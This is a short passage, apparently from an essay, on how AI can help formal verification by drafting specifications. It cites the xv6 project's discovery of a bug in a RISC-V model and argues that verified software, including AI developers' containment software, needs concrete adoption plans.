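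AI also helps somewhat with specifications and assumptions. It can draft a specification, which tools can then test for weaknesses. The xv6 project found a bug in the official RISC-V model, which its proofs relied on. The researchers also compared their own model with a real circuit board, which is much easier than comparing a traffic model with a real city.

As in the earlier programmes, though, proofs that are easy to produce help only where engineers can state precisely what must be proved. The software containing a model is therefore a much better target for proof than the model's judgement.

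Someone also has to use the verified software. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making concrete plans for their adoption. DARPA's unused tools show why such plans matter. AI developers may find adoption easier than weapons contractors do, because they run their own containment software and suffer when it fails, as Amazon does with its databases.
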